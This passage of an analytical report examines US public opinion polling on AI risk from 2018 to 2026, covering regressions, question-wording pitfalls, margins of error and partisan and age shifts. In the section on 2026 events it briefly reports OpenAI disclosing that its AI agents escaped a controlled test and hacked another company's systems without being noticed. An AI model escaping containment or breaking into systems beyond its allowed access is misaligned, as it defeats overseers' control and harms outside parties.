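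Inattentive answers may have added to the difference. Someone who clicked at random would probably score low and show little concern about any particular risk. Consistent with this, low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits. 54% of them thought creating abundance was a good reason to build superhuman AI, compared with 71% of high scorers. Bogus respondents who say yes to everything could also claim to be experts and support unrestricted development.

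### Separating the causes

A crosstab compares groups on one trait at a time, even though the groups may differ in many other ways. A regression estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. A simple version is

support = a + b₁(age) + b₂(sex) + b₃(trust) + b₄(perceived risk) + error.

b₁ is the expected difference in support between people who are one unit apart in age but alike in sex, trust and perceived risk.

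*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a Sentience Institute survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 their support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced systems, including AI smarter than humans. The levels of support are now out of date, but the survey gives an early picture of how opinions about AI relate to one another.

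Demographic traits, politics and exposure to AI together explained only 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI systems raised these figures to 28% and 20%. Adding perceived risk, which covered extinction and harm to oneself, other Americans and future generations, raised both to 46%. People who rated the risk one standard deviation higher (1.62 points on a 7-point scale) tended to support a slowdown by about 0.8 points more and bans by about 1 point more.

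People who trusted government more were less supportive of a slowdown (correlation −0.28), but they also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, which went with opposition to a slowdown. Among people with similar trust in companies and AI, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive. Greater exposure to AI also went with less support, but this link disappeared once the regression included trust.

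Older people supported restrictions more than the risk they perceived would predict. The standardized coefficient of age on support for a slowdown rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, whose own coefficient was 0.49. This implies a coefficient of about −0.12 for age on perceived risk ((0.03 − 0.09) / 0.49). Older adults therefore saw slightly less risk than younger adults with similar trust and other traits, but wanted at least as much restraint. Annenberg's oldest respondents showed a similar combination three years later.

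None of this proves that perceived risk causes support for restrictions. The same people answered both sets of questions in one survey, and a general dislike of AI could lead someone both to call it dangerous and to support a ban. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test for cause and effect.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, partly replicated these findings. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States, and asked whether AI requires regulation. People who saw more risk were again more supportive of regulation, as were those who were older, better educated, richer or more knowledgeable about AI. Sex and political ideology made no significant difference. These results combine all seven countries, so they may not hold for Americans alone.

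The results for trust did not replicate. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms was significantly related to support for regulation. This may be because the questions differed. Someone who trusts AI companies can agree that they need some rules but oppose a law to slow them down.

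## How opinion has changed since 2018

Poll results show a change in opinion only if pollsters asked the same question of the same kind of sample each time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare and that most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

### How mismatched polls create false trends

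In May 2023, Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 registered voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Fear of AI appears to have risen sharply, stayed the same or collapsed since then, depending on which 2026 poll is used for comparison.

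| 2023 result | 2026 result | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 61%: AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters/Ipsos) | 73%: concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | +12 |
| 61%: AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters/Ipsos) | 62%: worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | +1 |
| 76%: AI could eventually threaten human existence (AI Policy Institute/YouGov) | 27%: AI is likely to cause human extinction (Jain) | −49 |

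The last row compares answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that half the electorate stopped worrying. In 2023 voters only had to agree that AI might one day pose a threat, while in 2026 they had to say that extinction was likely.

Smaller differences in wording can also mislead. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. In March 2026, YouGov got 41% for an almost identical question about "a technology" instead of AI. Someone who overlooked that change would conclude that fear of AI had levelled off.

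Even polls with the same pollster and answer scale aren't comparable if the questions differ. In March 2026, 80% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In September, 73% gave those answers, but to a question about human survival, so the seven-point difference doesn't show that concern fell. The share who were "very concerned" was 38% both times, which is a coincidence and not evidence of stable opinion.

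The AI Policy Institute's polls are hard to compare over time because their samples changed. In July 2023, 62% of registered voters from YouGov's panel were more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2026, between 55% and 57% of likely voters recruited through other panels were. The drop is slightly larger than sampling error, but it may reflect the change in voter population and panels, especially since concern held steady or rose on most repeated questions over the same years.

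### Surveys from 2018 and 2023

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes one of the first detailed surveys on the subject. YouGov interviewed 2,000 adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Each respondent considered five AI-related problems, chosen at random from a list of 13. They judged how likely each problem was to affect many people within ten years, and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it carefully. The average importance rating for every problem fell between "somewhat important" and "very important".

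Two of the 13 problems were close to loss of control. One, "value alignment", was that AI systems might unintentionally act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. The other, "critical AI systems failures", was that accidents in military systems or infrastructure might kill at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents thought the second was less likely and rated it less important to manage, even though it was far worse. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people considered the low probability when judging importance. Respondents in 2026 may have done something similar when they rated job losses as a higher risk than extinction.

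The 2018 survey also found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots require careful management, so a large majority endorsed a general call for caution long before the events of 2026. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* reports similar concern in July 2023, when 86% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's first poll believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. In June 2026, 84% agreed with the institute's statement about losing control and Congress. That is only two points above the 2018 figure, but the two statements make different claims, so the figures don't show that opinion stood still.

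Trust in companies may have changed more. In 2018, 41% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. In the institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. A reversal since 2018 is plausible, but these two questions can't establish it, because a voter with little confidence in the government may still prefer it to companies regulating themselves.

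In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. It then used a statistical model to estimate how the whole population would answer. An estimated 4% would pick AI and 42% nuclear war. AI ranked last of the five specific causes, behind nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic.

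In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of adult citizens named AI as one of the likeliest causes of extinction. YouGov let people choose up to three causes, and they chose about two on average, so the result doesn't show that the share had quadrupled. The ranking is a little more informative. AI still came behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), so there is no sign that it had overtaken any of them by then. None of the polls considered here has repeated the comparison since the events of 2026.

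Rethink Priorities also found that answers about extinction from AI depended on the deadline in the question. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no deadline, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. Only 28% of adults told Rethink Priorities that in their daily lives they worried at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects.

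Polls taken a few months apart in 2023 could produce very different results. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll earlier that year put the figure at 9%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something more threatening, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between the extremes.

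### What repeated questions show

Some pollsters have asked the same question more than once. If the two samples are independent, the margin of error for the change between them is

√(m₁² + m₂²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two polls. Quinnipiac's polls show how to apply this. It reported a margin of ±3.3 points for March 2026, including the design effect, but the ±2.5 it reported for April 2025 is what a simple random sample of 1,562 people would have. Applying the March design effect of about 1.6 widens the April margin to ±3.1, so the margin for the change is √(3.1² + 3.3²), or about ±4.5 points.

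The table uses the same method for the other polls. Fox News also seems to report a margin that doesn't include a design effect, so the table uses Quinnipiac's design effect for it. Where only the margin for later polls in a series is known, earlier ones are assumed to have had about the same margin. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the table uses the center's own calculations.

| Poll | Opinion | Earlier | Later | Change | Margin for the change |
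|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (Aug 2023) | +14 | ±2.5 |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% (Aug 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | 0 | ±2.5 |
| Balara (Fox News) | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (Dec 2023) | 63% (Dec 2025) | +7 | ±5.5 |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (Mar 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | +6 | ±5.7 |
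| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) | +11 | ±4.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (Apr 2025) | 74% (Mar 2026) | +5 | ±4.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) | −2 | ±4.9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | +2.5 | ±4.7 |
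| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | −2.4 | ±4.8 |
| Lange (Reuters/Ipsos) | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (Aug 2026) | 39% (Sept 2026) | +3 | ±4.2 |

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest of these series, having asked its probability panel the same question since 2021. Nearly all the increase in concern happened between December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and August 2023. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10% over the same months. Concern and excitement have barely changed since then, even though AI has become much more capable.

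Other polling series suggest that worry about AI dipped after 2023 and then recovered. In April 2023, 46% of adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2025) found that this share had fallen to 37% by March 2025 and risen to 43% three months later. The fall was well beyond sampling error, but the rise only just exceeded it. Gallup found a similar pattern in the share who think AI does more harm than good, which was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise would exceed sampling error even if each poll had a margin of ±4 points.

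Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in pessimism is among the largest in the table, but Quinnipiac first asked the question in April 2025, close to the low point in the other two series. The rise might look smaller if it had first asked in 2023. Part of the rise also came from people forming an opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and among people who had an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose eight points, from 54% to 62%.

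Opinion on jobs changed even more. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Growing pessimism about AI in general may therefore be more about work than loss of control. Research!America (2026), which promotes medical research, also found that since 2020 more Americans have come to see AI as a risk and fewer as a benefit, but the risks it named were job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data.

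Support for regulation was already high when pollsters began tracking it, and it has grown slowly since. The five-point rise in Quinnipiac's poll is barely larger than the poll's margin of error. Annenberg's increase is within its margin of error, but 1,241 people took part in both of its surveys, so the center could also measure how each person's answer had changed. This removes most of the error that comes from sampling different people each time. By this measure, the share saying government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, with a range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1, so a small increase is likely but not certain.

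The same comparison suggests that many people don't have firm opinions. The correlation between respondents' spring and summer answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that nobody's position relative to others had changed. Some people became more hopeful and others more worried, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals. Careless answers probably explain some of these changes, but a stable national figure still isn't proof that people's views are settled.

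### Who has changed their minds

Liberals have become much more worried that AI will end humanity, while conservatives have not. The share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals would exceed sampling error even if each poll had included only 250 of them. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, this rise alone would have added roughly five points to the national figure.

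Fox News found a similar pattern for worry about AI in general. Between late 2023 and December 2025, extreme or strong worry rose by 13 points among liberals, 10 among Democrats and 7 among all voters. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll also fits the pattern: slightly more Republicans (78%) than Democrats (75%) thought AI could eventually threaten human existence.

The change of president in January 2025 may be one reason. Liberals may trust a Trump administration less to keep AI under control, or they may associate AI companies with it. The fear of extinction has become more partisan since 2023, even though Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to the institute's statement about Congress in June 2026. That statement mentioned neither extinction nor the president, and it was polled only once, so the partisan gap on it may have been different in earlier years.

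Young adults have also become more negative. Pew Research Center found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but among those under 30 it was still rising in 2026. Gallup found that attitudes had worsened particularly among young adults, and Fox News found a 13-point rise in worry among voters under 30. The Fox result would be weak evidence alone, because each poll included only about 150 young voters and the margin of error on that rise would be around ±14 points, but Pew and Gallup found change in the same direction.

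The pattern was different in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe found that 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each of the AI problems they were shown very important to manage, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. The size of the shift is unknown because the questions differ, but answers to Pew's repeated question confirm that young people's views have been moving in the direction that would close such a gap.

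### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

Several events in 2026 could have made people more afraid of losing control of AI. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over concerns that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Lange reports that Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. The White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that leading companies made at the end of September, might instead have reassured people.

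Pew and Annenberg finished their 2026 interviews by 19 July, too early to capture any effect of the September events. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac repeated earlier questions after those events, and neither found a change larger than sampling error. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% was the highest since the series began in March, but only three points above August's. Quinnipiac found pessimism about daily life two points lower in September than in March. Its September poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

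These results make a large shift in general attitudes unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Quinnipiac's change of −2 points has a margin of error of ±4.9, so the true change could be a rise of almost three points. The true change in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. If the AI companies' calls for a slowdown had turned one in 20 of the 69% who had followed that news against AI, the national figure would have risen by about 3.5 points (0.69 × 5). A poll of 1,277 people can't reliably detect a change that small.

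Some pollsters found stable opinion, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern. In its Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People could have come to see the risks as more serious without changing their expectations about daily life, because someone can become more afraid of rogue agents and still expect AI to be useful at work.

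This is also the main weakness of the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac comparisons, because neither repeated question was about control. Someone who already thought AI was bad for society in August could not have shown in September that she had also begun to fear losing control of it. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better measure, but there is no earlier result from that question to compare with the 73%.

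Even a clear rise in September wouldn't have shown which event caused it. Campaigns for the midterm elections were under way, and opposition to local data centres had already grown by about 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys. To isolate one event's effect, pollsters would need to survey people just before and just after it. Annenberg came close to this when it interviewed half of its summer sample in late June and the other half in July. But each half had a margin of error of about ±5 points, so comparing them could reliably detect only a change of about seven points or more.

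The effect of the White House accord is even harder to judge, because the poll taken just before companies signed it sampled adults, while the November poll sampled registered voters. Among people who gave an opinion, Trump's approval on AI was the same in both polls, which suggests that the accord did little for his standing.

### How warnings affect people

In spring 2023, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, and YouGov asked about the proposal in three ways. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, and another included a short statement of opposition. Support was between 58% and 61% in all three, so neither the leaders' backing nor the opposing statement seems to have affected it much.

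Rethink Priorities estimated 51% support and 25% opposition using a more neutral version of the question, which referred only to "some" technology leaders and explained why others disagreed. Hearing that experts are divided may reduce support for a pause by several points, but Rethink Priorities also used a different panel and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. These questions measured support for a policy, not fear of AI. Researchers could test the effect of warnings on fear by giving a random half of respondents a warning such as Coxon's, asking everyone the same question about control, and asking again weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

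YouGov measured concern about extinction from AI at 46% within weeks of the 2023 open letter and at 37% two years later. Pew's measure of general concern about AI hardly fell over a similar period. Concern about extinction may depend more on recent news than general concern does. If so, some of the alarm that pollsters recorded in September 2026 could fade unless further incidents renew it.
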